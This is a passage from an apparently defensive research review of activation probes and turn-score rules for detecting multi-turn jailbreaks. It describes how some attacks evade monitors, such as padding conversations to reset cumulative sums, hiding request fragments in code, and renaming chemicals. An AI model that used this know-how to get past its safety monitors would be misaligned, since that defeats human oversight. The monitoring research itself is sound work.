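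### Transfer between attack frameworks

If harm moves to a new direction in a conversation, it matters whether that direction is the same across attacks. Husieva and Alvarez fitted directions on one attack framework and tested them on another. Each direction worked best on the framework it was fitted on, and transfer to other frameworks was moderate overall and especially limited for X-Teaming. The directions had low cosine similarity, meaning the angles between them were large. The researchers infer that different attacks follow distinct but related directions through a broader "harmfulness subspace".

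Low cosines and moderate transfer are less surprising together than they seem. Suppose that the activations of harmful and benign conversations form two equally round clouds whose centres lie d′ standard deviations apart. A probe at an angle θ to the line between the centres keeps a share cos θ of that separation, so

AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

Even with a cosine of 0.3, the AUROC is 0.86 when d′ = 5 and 0.74 when d′ = 3. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are much more aligned than chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

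Tsatsos derives the cosine rule and tested it by applying probes trained on base models to reasoning models distilled from them. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. The rule predicts that the old probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%, and their AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011. Part of the rotation was apparently in directions that the probe ignores. His 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, rotated by comparable amounts, so the angle is weak evidence of a change specific to harmfulness.

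Sampling noise also lowers cosines. Suppose activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, and two directions were fitted on separate samples of 100 harmful and 100 benign texts, drawn from the same two distributions with d′ = 3. Their expected cosine would be about 0.1. The noise is smaller in practice because real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and the frameworks here share their goals. Even so, the natural baseline for a cosine between the Crescendo and X-Teaming directions is the cosine between directions fitted on two halves of the Crescendo data.

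The AUROC on an unseen framework is a better guide for a developer than the angle. By that measure, a probe refitted on one attack framework doesn't reliably catch attacks from the others, and X-Teaming is the clearest example.

### Separable conversations and missed attacks

Husieva and Alvarez offer their results as one possible explanation for why single-turn probes degrade in conversations. They did not test how many attacks a deployed probe misses when its threshold is set on single prompts. Their single-turn direction is close to such a probe, but they measure it with AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Their comparison of token positions also reports the median over all layers, whereas a developer would normally pick one good layer.

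A probe with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many attacks. If the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 catches about 32% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and 13% at a 1% rate. At an AUROC of 0.90, it catches 57% and 30%. These figures assume that the developer has reset the threshold on benign conversations. With the old threshold, the probe could catch far fewer attacks, or it could catch more but raise many more false alarms.

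Luo and colleagues measured this gap on their wrapped prompts. The AUROC for separating harmful from benign requests was still 0.803. With a threshold that flagged 5.7% of benign prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and 4 of the 27 that would otherwise have succeeded.

The study is also correlational, as Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge. A linear probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so a readable signal doesn't show that the model recognises the harm and complies anyway. They propose to test this by intervening on the activations. One could, for instance, add the final-turn direction to the activations late in a conversation and see whether the model refuses more often. Whether the model uses the signal matters for explaining why the attacks succeed, but much less for monitoring, since a probe can use any reliable trace of harm.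 It remains unclear how many successful attacks a refitted probe would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate when the benign conversations cover the same subjects as the attacks.

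## Which tokens and how much history to read

Bullwinkel and colleagues took activations from the model's reply, whereas Husieva and Alvarez took them from the end of the user's message. A developer's choice between the two determines when the score is available and which kinds of harm the probe can detect.

| Reading point | What the activation can hold | When the score is available | What it cannot see |
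|---|---|---|---|
| Last message token | The whole conversation, including the user's latest request | Before the model writes anything | Harm that the reply adds, except as a prediction |
| End-of-turn token and the template tokens after it | The same text, plus the model's preparation to comply or refuse | Before the model writes anything | Harm that the reply adds; also any attack the model is about to accept, if the probe has learned to detect refusal |
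| Every token of the user's message | For each token, the conversation up to that token | Before the model writes anything | Harm that the reply adds; at early tokens, also the rest of the message |
| Tokens of the reply | The conversation and the reply so far | While the model writes | Whatever the model has not yet written |

### Harmfulness and refusal at the end of a prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the last message token and the tokens just after it encode different things, even though attention gives them all access to the whole message. They gave single prompts to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct and compared the last message token with the last token of the chat template, where the model begins its reply. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, that final template token comes a few tokens after the end-of-turn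 token, because the header of the assistant's turn lies between them. Husieva and Alvarez adopted the method but read the end-of-turn token, so the two studies' results for the later position are not strictly comparable.

Deleting the template tokens after the message lowered the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse apparently forms at these tokens, which have no content of their own.

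They then computed two reference points for each layer: the mean activation of harmful prompts that the model refused, μ_r, and that of harmless prompts that it accepted, μ_a. The score of a new prompt is

s(h) = cos(h, μ_r) − cos(h, μ_a)

which is positive when h is closer to the refused harmful prompts. The two reference groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so they cannot reveal which of the two the clusters reflect. The model's mistakes can. One kind of mistake is a harmful prompt that the model accepted, and the other is a harmless prompt that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" in financial trading. At the last message token, the accepted harmful prompts mostly lay with the harmful group and the refused harmless prompts with the harmless group. At the last template token, both kinds switched sides. The researchers also checked every position from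 two tokens before the last message token to the end of the template. Only the last message token sorted both kinds of mistakes by harmfulness in all three models.

Clusters show only correlation, so the team also changed the activations. Their harmfulness direction was the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts at the last message token. Their refusal direction was the corresponding difference between refused and accepted prompts at the last template token. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless prompts made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

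A model may refuse after steering because it now treats the prompt as harmful, or only because the steering triggered refusal phrases. To tell which, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly" only if steering made the model treat the prompt as harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction did change answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

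This reply-inversion test is good evidence that the models use the harmfulness direction when they judge a prompt, though the two interventions were applied to different tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all input tokens because it had almost no effect otherwise. The token positions also don't perfectly separate harmfulness from refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the middle layers, refusal depends more on the template tokens but can still be present at punctuation marks within the instruction. The last message token is often a punctuation mark, so it may carry refusal information too.

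This finding matters for training probes because these models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, so in an ordinary training set "harmful" and "about to be refused" are almost the same label. A probe trained at the template tokens can do well on such data by detecting refusal. But an escalation attack succeeds when the model does not refuse, so this probe would tend to score successful attacks as benign. Earlier work found that jailbreak prompts resemble harmless ones at the last template token, but Zhao and colleagues note that this may only mean that the model accepts both. Many papers describe reading "the last token of the prompt", which is usually a template token after chat formatting, so anyone reusing such a probe should check which token it reads.

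### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the last message token into a detector called Latent Guard. It computes the reference points from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, averages s(h) over all layers, and flags a prompt when the average is above zero. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, which runs as a separate model. All the attack prompts had succeeded against the target model, so the test avoids one weakness of Husieva and Alvarez's comparison, which mixed successful and failed attacks. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

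| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates | Plain harmful, accepted | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0 / 100.0 | 41.6 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 76.0 | 93.9 / 45.5 | 100.0 / 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0 / 99.2 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 78.5 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100.0 / 97.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 54.6 / 59.4 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

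Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, with almost no extra computation. The persuasion column is the most relevant to escalation attacks because its prompts present the harmful request in respectable language, for example as an exercise in defensive security. Latent Guard missed 25% to 58% of these prompts. In some of the missed cases, the model's activation at the last message token lay on the harmless side. Mild wording can therefore weaken the harmfulness signal even at the position where it is clearest.

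The detector also did badly on text unlike its reference prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, it caught 34.0% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama 3, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. With Llama 2 it caught 72.7% but also flagged 64.7% of the safe messages. One reason may be that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Adding about 50 examples from the target category to the reference set raised Qwen2's detection of sexual content in OpenAI's moderation dataset from 21.5% to 94.1%. These figures cover only unsafe texts, so they don't measure any change in the false-alarm rate.

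In another test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but the harmfulness score at the last message token hardly changed. So a model can comply while the signal a monitor would use remains, as Husieva and Alvarez propose for escalation attacks. But every experiment with Latent Guard used single prompts and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its threshold of zero and reference points may not hold for a message that follows ten turns of conversation.

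### Every token of the user's message

A probe that reads one token can miss a harmful request in the middle of a message. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes at the final prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, using plain harmful and benign prompts. The probes flagged about 95% of harmful requests from a held-out benchmark. When Doda wrapped the same requests in jailbreak templates, the rates fell to 72.2%, 86.9% and 63.6%, respectively. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all 279 the probe scored above its threshold at the tokens of that request.

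One remedy, scoring every token and keeping the highest score, flagged every jailbreak prompt but also every benign prompt in XSTest. In Llama, the highest token score of a benign XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, while the score at its final token averaged 0.229. Doda takes the high scores at the embedded requests as evidence that the harm was visible earlier in the prompt, but this evidence is weak if every harmless prompt also contains a token that scores above the threshold. Measuring how often the probe fires on a harmless request inside the same templates could settle this.

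Taking the maximum over tokens fails partly because each token is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, a 400-token message would raise a false alarm 33% of the time. It also fails because Doda's probe learned its direction from final tokens only. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token of a text and took the maximum, which lowered the AUROC in every case across a range of concepts. The experiment did not include directions fitted on all tokens, which might do better. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audited probes that detect compliance. Reading the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains, compared with 0.932 for averaging over the reply alone, 0.885 for the maximum over tokens and 0.853 for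 averaging over all tokens.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which used Llama-3.3-70B, compares the plain average and maximum with two intermediate rules. One takes the highest average score within a sliding window, so an isolated spike counts for little. The other takes a weighted sum in which high-scoring tokens count more. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe with softmax weights of this general kind, learned through attention, raised too many alarms on long inputs, so they tried probes that take the highest token score or the highest window average when in use.

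Doda's own alternative uses two hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical models of sequences. One is fitted to the token-by-token activations of harmful prompts and the other to those of benign prompts. The score is the difference in log-likelihood per token between the two models. This method flagged 97% to 98% of the jailbreak prompts and 6% to 15% of the benign XSTest prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the final-token probe. Doda offers it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, but it shows that the earlier tokens contain usable information if the method learns what ordinary sequences look like.

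### The latest message with or without its history

Whichever tokens the probe reads, the developer also has to decide what text the model processes before them. Running only the latest message through the model produces an activation like those the single-turn probe learned from. This takes an extra forward pass because the activations already computed depend on the history. The pass can stop at the layer that the probe reads, and it takes little compute for a short message. If a user sends 50 tokens and the model replies with 400, the extra pass covers only the user's 50. However, the model then doesn't process any of the earlier text that the message refers to.

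Reading the message in context keeps those references without extra computation, but the history moves the activation away from the training data of a probe trained on single prompts. A probe trained on conversations can use the history, so the better option may depend on how the probe was trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe, trained on isolated pairs, usually classed the most reply tokens as harmful when the model processed only the last exchange, whereas Husieva and Alvarez's directions, fitted on conversations, worked better with the full history.

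Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, made the same comparison without activations. They fine-tuned a separate text encoder and classified each input by its distance to typical harmful and benign examples. On multi-turn attacks, the detector was more accurate when it received all the user's messages so far than when it received only the latest one. They trained the detector and set its threshold on complete single prompts, so the history helped even without training on partial conversations. But the attacks replaced words using a cipher and spread the instructions over several messages, so a single message was often just a fragment, and history may help less against fluent escalation attacks. The detector also left out the model's replies, which the last message of a Crescendo attack often refers to.

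The evidence is weak for using a short window of history as a compromise between reading the latest exchange alone and reading the whole conversation. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, adding one earlier exchange usually caused the sharpest fall in the harmful share. A window of two exchanges would therefore lose much of the benefit that a single-prompt probe gets from reading the latest exchange alone, and it could still leave out the turn that the user refers to.

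### Reading the reply together with the conversation

A reply can look harmless out of context, so a probe that reads it needs the conversation too. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that got past an earlier defence with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. In one, attackers hid pieces of a question across a body of code and asked the model to reassemble it. In the other, they had the model replace chemical names with innocuous terms such as "food flavorings", which only someone who had seen the prompt could decode.

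Anthropic's researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then the growing reply, using the full conversation as context. They paid people to attack the old and new systems with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, so the old system's rate was about 2.1 times as high. This is weak evidence that the new system is more robust, because with so few vulnerabilities, an equally robust system would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because it used a larger language model to check the replies.

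The team then trained a linear probe to do the same job with the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, joining the activations from all layers into one long vector. The probe gives each token t a score z_t. During training, the researchers average each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Averaging over a window of tokens prevents one token with an odd activation from triggering an alarm by itself. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

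Because each exchange has a single label, a standard loss would penalise low scores on a harmless opening just because something harmful follows. The researchers therefore weight each token's loss by exp(z̄_t), divided by the sum of these values over the exchange. If a harmful exchange has a token scoring −4 in its harmless opening and one scoring 3 in its harmful part, the harmful token gets e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times the weight, so the probe can leave the opening at −4 with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the highest scores get the most weight, which strongly discourages false alarms. This weighting suits escalation attacks, where most of the conversation is harmless.

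The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose data they had not used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Dropping either the smoothing or the weighting made the result worse, as did reading fewer layers. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific requests. The probe may have missed more than 1.4% of the harmful replies, because an attack can also fail when the reply contains too little harmful detail. The test also counted an attack as stopped even if the alarm came after some harmful text, which the researchers acknowledge may make the success rate look too low.

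In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The combined score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. These are the best published error rates for a probe on replies in context, but they cover one area of harm in a closed model. The results also don't separate gradual escalation from other attacks, so it isn't clear how well the probe detects a conversation like Crescendo's.

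### How both findings can be true

Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the model represents the answers in escalation attacks as benign, while Husieva and Alvarez concluded that harm becomes easier to detect as the conversation goes on. The two studies measured different things. Husieva and Alvarez note that Bullwinkel and colleagues probed the reply, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found the harmfulness signal in the prompt. The two studies also used different types of probe, so there are four combinations of probe type and text (prompt or reply).

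| Reading point | Probe fitted on isolated examples | Probe fitted on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | Weaker separation (Husieva and Alvarez) | Strongest separation among their directions (Husieva and Alvarez) |
| Model's reply | Most tokens classed as benign by the end (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Not measured in either study |

The two studies draw their main conclusions from the bottom-left and top-right cells, which don't contradict each other. The old probe could fail on the reply because the model represents harm along a different direction there, as Husieva and Alvarez suppose, or because the model represents harm when it processes the request and loses that signal while it writes the answer. Anthropic's probe comes closest to filling the empty cell, since it was trained on whole exchanges and reads replies in context. Its low attack success rate suggests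 that harm stays readable in the reply, at least for the attacks in that test.

A direct test would fill all four cells using the same model and conversations. The harmful class would be successful escalation attacks, with failed ones scored separately. The benign class would be conversations of the same length on the same subjects. At each reading point, the researchers would fit one probe on isolated examples and one on conversations, then test both on goals and attack frameworks absent from training. They would need to set all four probes to the same false-alarm rate per conversation.

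If the probe fitted on conversations detects the harmful replies, then Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe used the wrong direction, and retraining should fix it. If it detects harm at the end of the user's message but not in the replies, the signal fades as the model writes, and a monitor should rely on the message. If both refitted probes detect the failed attacks but miss the successful ones, then Husieva and Alvarez's separation came largely from the failed attacks. The reply-inversion test could add causal evidence by showing whether subtracting the refitted direction late in a conversation changes the model's answer when it is asked whether the exchange could cause harm.

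The experiment needs modest computing power but more data than either study used. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful attacks, and Husieva and Alvarez had 50 harmful test goals. With 200 independent successful attacks, a missed-attack rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

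## Keeping the single-turn probe and combining its scores across turns

The easiest way to catch more escalation attacks is to keep the probe and change only the rule that turns its scores into an alarm. The argument for this is that an attack leaves weak evidence on several turns, and applying a threshold to each turn separately discards most of it. The developer needs no attack conversations for training, only benign ones for setting the threshold. The extra computation is a few additions per turn.

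Combining scores across turns, like lowering the threshold, can work only if the probe's direction w still partly separates attacks from benign conversations. If, as Husieva and Alvarez propose, the signal has moved away from w, the summed scores are mostly noise.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the conversations that a better rule should catch. A conversation qualifies if it violates a policy as a whole, its highest turn score stays below the per-turn threshold, and some function of its history exceeds a separate threshold. As written, the last condition excludes almost nothing, because a function that always outputs 1 would meet it. The definition becomes useful once it also limits how often the function may exceed its threshold on benign conversations.

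### Five ways to combine turn scores

In the table, s_t is the probe's score for turn t, converted to a probability between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Value compared with the threshold after turn t | What raises the value |
|---|---|---|
| Per-turn threshold | s_t | One high turn, when it occurs |
| Running maximum | M_t = max(s_1, …, s_t) | One high turn, for the rest of the conversation |
| Mean | A_t = (s_1 + … + s_t) / t | A high level over most of the conversation |
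| Exponential moving average | E_t = λ s_t + (1 − λ) E_(t−1), with E_1 = s_1 | A high level over the last few turns |
| Cumulative sum | S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t − c), with S_0 = 0 | Many turns above c, even slightly above it |

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest turn. The constant c is subtracted at every turn so that ordinary turns pull the sum back towards zero.

Several published monitors apply an exponential moving average to token scores. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, uses λ = 0.3, so all the text ten or more tokens back has a combined weight of under 3%. Such smoothing evens out spikes within a reply but carries almost nothing over from earlier turns. To combine evidence across a conversation, the average has to run over turn scores.

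### One threshold, set per turn or per conversation

If an alarm at any turn flags the whole conversation, a per-turn threshold τ is the same rule as a threshold τ on the running maximum, because the highest score exceeds τ exactly when some turn's score does. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) uses this fact to monitor AI agents, where a verifier scores each action and the monitor must predict whether the agent will fail. The practical difference is whether the developer chooses τ from the scores of single benign turns or from the highest scores of whole benign conversations.

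Choosing τ from single turns goes wrong as conversations get longer. If the false-alarm rate per turn is p and the turns are independent, the false-alarm rate over n turns is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a per-turn false positive rate of p = 1%, the share of benign conversations flagged rises from 9.6% over 10 turns to 18.2% over 20 and 39.5% over 50. To keep that share at 1% over 20 turns, the developer would need p = 1 − 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.05% per turn.

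The stricter threshold detects fewer attacks. Suppose that benign turn scores follow a normal curve, and that scores for the one revealing turn of an attack follow a normal curve with the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. At a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, and the revealing turn crosses it 75% of the time. At 0.05% per turn, the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above the benign mean, and the revealing turn crosses it only 39% of the time.

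Scores from different turns of a real conversation are not independent. A conversation about poisons, for example, tends to score high throughout, and a probe that reads every turn in context processes the same early messages each time. If the scores are normally distributed and any two turns have a correlation of 0.5, a 1% false-positive rate per turn produces false alarms in about 10% of 20-turn conversations, compared with 18.2% if the turns were independent. A developer who assumes independence would therefore usually set the threshold higher than necessary and miss more attacks.

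Sadhuka and colleagues choose a threshold without modelling the correlation between steps. They run the monitor on benign sequences, record the highest value in each, and place the threshold near the top of these maxima, which already reflect any dependence between steps. A small sample may by chance contain no difficult cases, so they use a binomial bound to choose which of the ranked maxima becomes the threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate within its target with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, a 1% target requires at least 299 benign conversations, and with exactly 299 the threshold is the highest maximum in the sample. A 0.1% target requires at least 2,995.

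*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of threshold on harmful conversations. One of its two calibration methods controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration samples, which is equivalent to counting one extra false alarm. With 999 benign conversations and a 1% target, the threshold may flag nine. The other method controls the rate with high confidence, as the binomial bound does. On the same 999 conversations, the binomial bound would allow only four false alarms at 95% confidence.

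The multi-turn data came from Anthropic's red-teaming collection, in which people tried to draw harmful answers from a language model. Llama Guard scored each turn by reading the conversation up to that turn. The single threshold kept false alarms within the target. The density-ratio rule of Sadhuka and colleagues, which learns at every step how much likelier the scores so far are in a bad sequence than in a good one, caught the most attacks. The single threshold raised its alarms earlier, but delay is measured only on the attacks that a monitor catches, so a rule that also catches some slow attacks has a longer average delay.

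Sadhuka and colleagues found that the more elaborate rule caught more failures than a threshold on raw scores, and caught them sooner, across six datasets of agent tasks, but Schirmer and colleagues found the simple threshold about as good. Neither paper tested a harmfulness probe. In the red-teaming test, the share of attacks caught levelled off below 80% for every rule, which suggests that Llama Guard's scores limited the result more than the choice of rule did.

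A threshold set on whole conversations is valid only for conversations similar to those in the calibration sample, including in length. The highest score across 50 turns tends to exceed the highest across 10, so a threshold that causes false alarms in 1% of short chats causes them in a larger share of long ones. Schirmer and colleagues note that their single threshold ignores any systematic change in scores over time, and they suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. A developer could adapt this to a harmfulness probe by setting separate thresholds for turns 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on, and dividing the permitted false alarms among them.

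### Three conversations on which the rules disagree

Three invented conversations show that the rules respond to different patterns. The threshold is 0.5 for the maximum, the mean and the moving average (λ = 0.3). The cumulative sum uses c = 0.25 and raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.6. Values that raise an alarm are in bold.

| Conversation | Turn scores | Maximum | Mean | Moving average | Cumulative sum |
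|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with an open request at the end | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.29 | 0.32 | **0.65** |
| Attack that climbs slowly | 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.40 | **0.63** |
| Benign talk on a sensitive subject | 0.35 at every turn | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.70** at turn 7 |

In the first attack, three harmless turns dilute the score of the one harmful turn, so both averages miss the attack. The averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with short harmful passages inside long code. Harmless turns do not affect the maximum.

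The scores in the slow climb never cross 0.5, so the maximum misses it. The cumulative sum goes 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.63 and raises an alarm at the fourth turn. This kind of conversation fits the definition given by Mishra and colleagues.

The benign conversation might be a nurse asking about overdoses. Each turn adds 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so the sum reaches exactly 0.60 after six turns and exceeds the limit at the seventh. The sum flags all three conversations in this example, so it doesn't distinguish the attacks from the benign one.

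Better constants, such as c = 0.35 with an alarm above 0.25, would separate these three. The open request then reaches 0.55, the slow climb reaches 0.28 and the benign talk stays at zero. But another benign talk at a steady 0.40 would raise an alarm at turn 6. Any conversation whose scores stay above c will eventually raise an alarm, while the method will miss any attack whose scores stay below c. In effect, c is a lower threshold for persistent scores, and the developer has to set it above the usual level of the hard negatives.

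An attacker can also exploit the allowance by padding the conversation with harmless messages. If the user in the slow climb adds a message scoring 0.05 after each of the first three turns, the scores become 0.30, 0.05, 0.40, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.48. With c = 0.25, each harmless turn resets the sum to zero, so the sum never exceeds 0.23. Padding doesn't help against the running maximum, which never falls. A monitor that uses both rules would therefore catch the open request despite padding, but not the padded slow climb.

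### What averages and sums add

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves a limit on averages that explains the misses in the table. He works on a firewall between applications and language models that matches messages against text patterns, without reading activations. If every turn has the same score s, and the weights w_i are any positive numbers, then

(Σ s w_i) / (Σ w_i) = s

If every turn scores s, the average is s whether the conversation has one turn or twenty, so it doesn't rise when the same score persists. More generally, a weighted average can never exceed the highest score that goes into it, so at the same threshold it can't flag any conversation that the running maximum misses. This limit also applies to the exponential moving average, which is a weighted average.

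The proof does not rule out averaging the scores and giving the average its own threshold. In the invented conversations, a threshold of 0.38 on the mean would catch the slow climb, which averages 0.41, and pass the benign conversation, which averages 0.35. Averages also become less noisy with more turns. Suppose that each turn of an attack scores half a standard deviation above a benign turn, which gives an AUROC of 0.64 per turn. Averaging over nine independent turns triples the separation and raises the AUROC to 0.86. If the turns have a correlation of 0.5, the AUROC rises only to about 0.68, because most of the noise in the average is shared by all nine turns. These gains also depend on scores being raised throughout the attack, but the opening turns of an escalation attack are harmless by design.

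Corll's own formula starts from the highest turn score, which he calls the peak, and adds credit for persistence:

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns matching any pattern) + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The category term is zero when no pattern matches. He adds 0.2 when scores rise strictly over at least the last three turns, and 0.7 when the user keeps repeating nearly the same message. He caps the total at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7. Four turns at 0.5 in one category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, whereas any weighted average gives 0.5. A single match worth 0.3 in the last of four turns gives 0.41, and the conversation passes. The bonus for rising scores measures change between turns, which other detectors use much more extensively.

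On 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the benign conversations. The test favours the formula, though, because the formula gives higher scores to persistent suspicion and the labels follow persistence. Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from suspicious sentences in four of his pattern categories, mostly placing them so that the suspicion persists or the categories vary. He also labelled 60 conversations with one such sentence among harmless turns as benign.

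The choice of 0.45 for the persistence weight also looks less solid on inspection. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted detection from 77.4% to 89.8% because two categories have a weight of 0.3, and 0.3 + 0.4 equals the blocking threshold of 0.7. A probe with continuous scores would not show this jump. Corll describes the final test conversations as held out from tuning, but the chart of the tuning runs lists the same numbers of attacks and benign conversations as the final test, and the same result at 0.45, so the reported rates may be optimistic.

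A developer would have to change the formula before using it with a probe. Corll counts a turn as a match if its score is above zero, which is true of every turn when the score is a probability. The developer would have to choose a lower cutoff at which a turn counts as suspicious, and this cutoff would raise the same difficulty as c. More fundamentally, neither Corll's formula nor the weighted average caught any of the attacks in SafeMTData, a collection of multi-turn attacks in the style of Crescendo. Those attacks contain no phrases that his patterns match, so every turn scores about zero, and combining the scores differently would not help.

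The cumulative sum comes from industrial quality control, where it detects that a process has shifted. Under certain assumptions it gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The observations must be independent, and they must change from one known distribution to another at a single unknown moment. Escalation is gradual and the turns are correlated, so the guarantee doesn't carry over, but the theory does show how to choose c. If benign and attack turns have normally distributed scores with means μ_b and μ_a and a common standard deviation σ, the evidence from one turn, as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is

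((μ_a − μ_b) / σ²) × (s_t − (μ_a + μ_b) / 2)

So c should be halfway between the two means. A developer who has only benign conversations has to guess the attack mean μ_a, which weakens the claim that this remedy needs no attack data. Under the theory, it is also better to sum a logistic-regression probe's linear score w · h + b, which is the log-odds, than to sum its probabilities.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reads activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, and keeps a cumulative sum of the excess over the benign average. On XGuard-Train, a large set of generated multi-turn attacks, the full system caught 88.7% of attacks with a 7.9% false-alarm rate. Without the cumulative sum, it caught 93.8% with a 13.8% false-alarm rate, and warned 1.49 turns before the model complied instead of 1.11. The sum therefore made the detector more cautious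 about raising alarms, but the comparison doesn't show that it made the detector better, because Yan and colleagues did not adjust the two versions to the same false-alarm rate.

They also trained the scorer on conversations, so the experiment is weak evidence about a single-turn probe. Setting c to the benign average could cause false alarms in longer chats, because ordinary turns don't lower the sum on average and chance fluctuations make it grow roughly with the square root of the number of turns. Their conversations average about five turns, too few for this to matter much.

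### How much text each score should cover

Any method that combines scores across turns must also choose what text the model processes to produce each score. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tests this choice with a detector called GradSafe, which uses gradients instead of activations. The detector appends a compliant opening such as "Sure" to the user's text and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. It then measures the cosine between this gradient, on a small set of safety-related parameters, and a reference direction averaged over isolated unsafe prompts. Each score requires a backward pass through the model, so the detector needs far more compute than a probe. Like a single-turn probe, it uses a fixed direction that comes from single prompts.

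The researchers dropped the model's replies and joined each user message with the W − 1 messages before it. They scored every such window and kept the highest score in the conversation:

S_W = max over t of S(m_(t−W+1), …, m_t)

With W = 1, this is a running maximum over messages scored in isolation. They compared 537 human-written multi-turn attacks from Li and colleagues' collection with 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar numbers of turns. They also ran Crescendo against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 200 harmful goals and kept the 149 attacks that succeeded. The table gives the AUROC.

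| User messages per window | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
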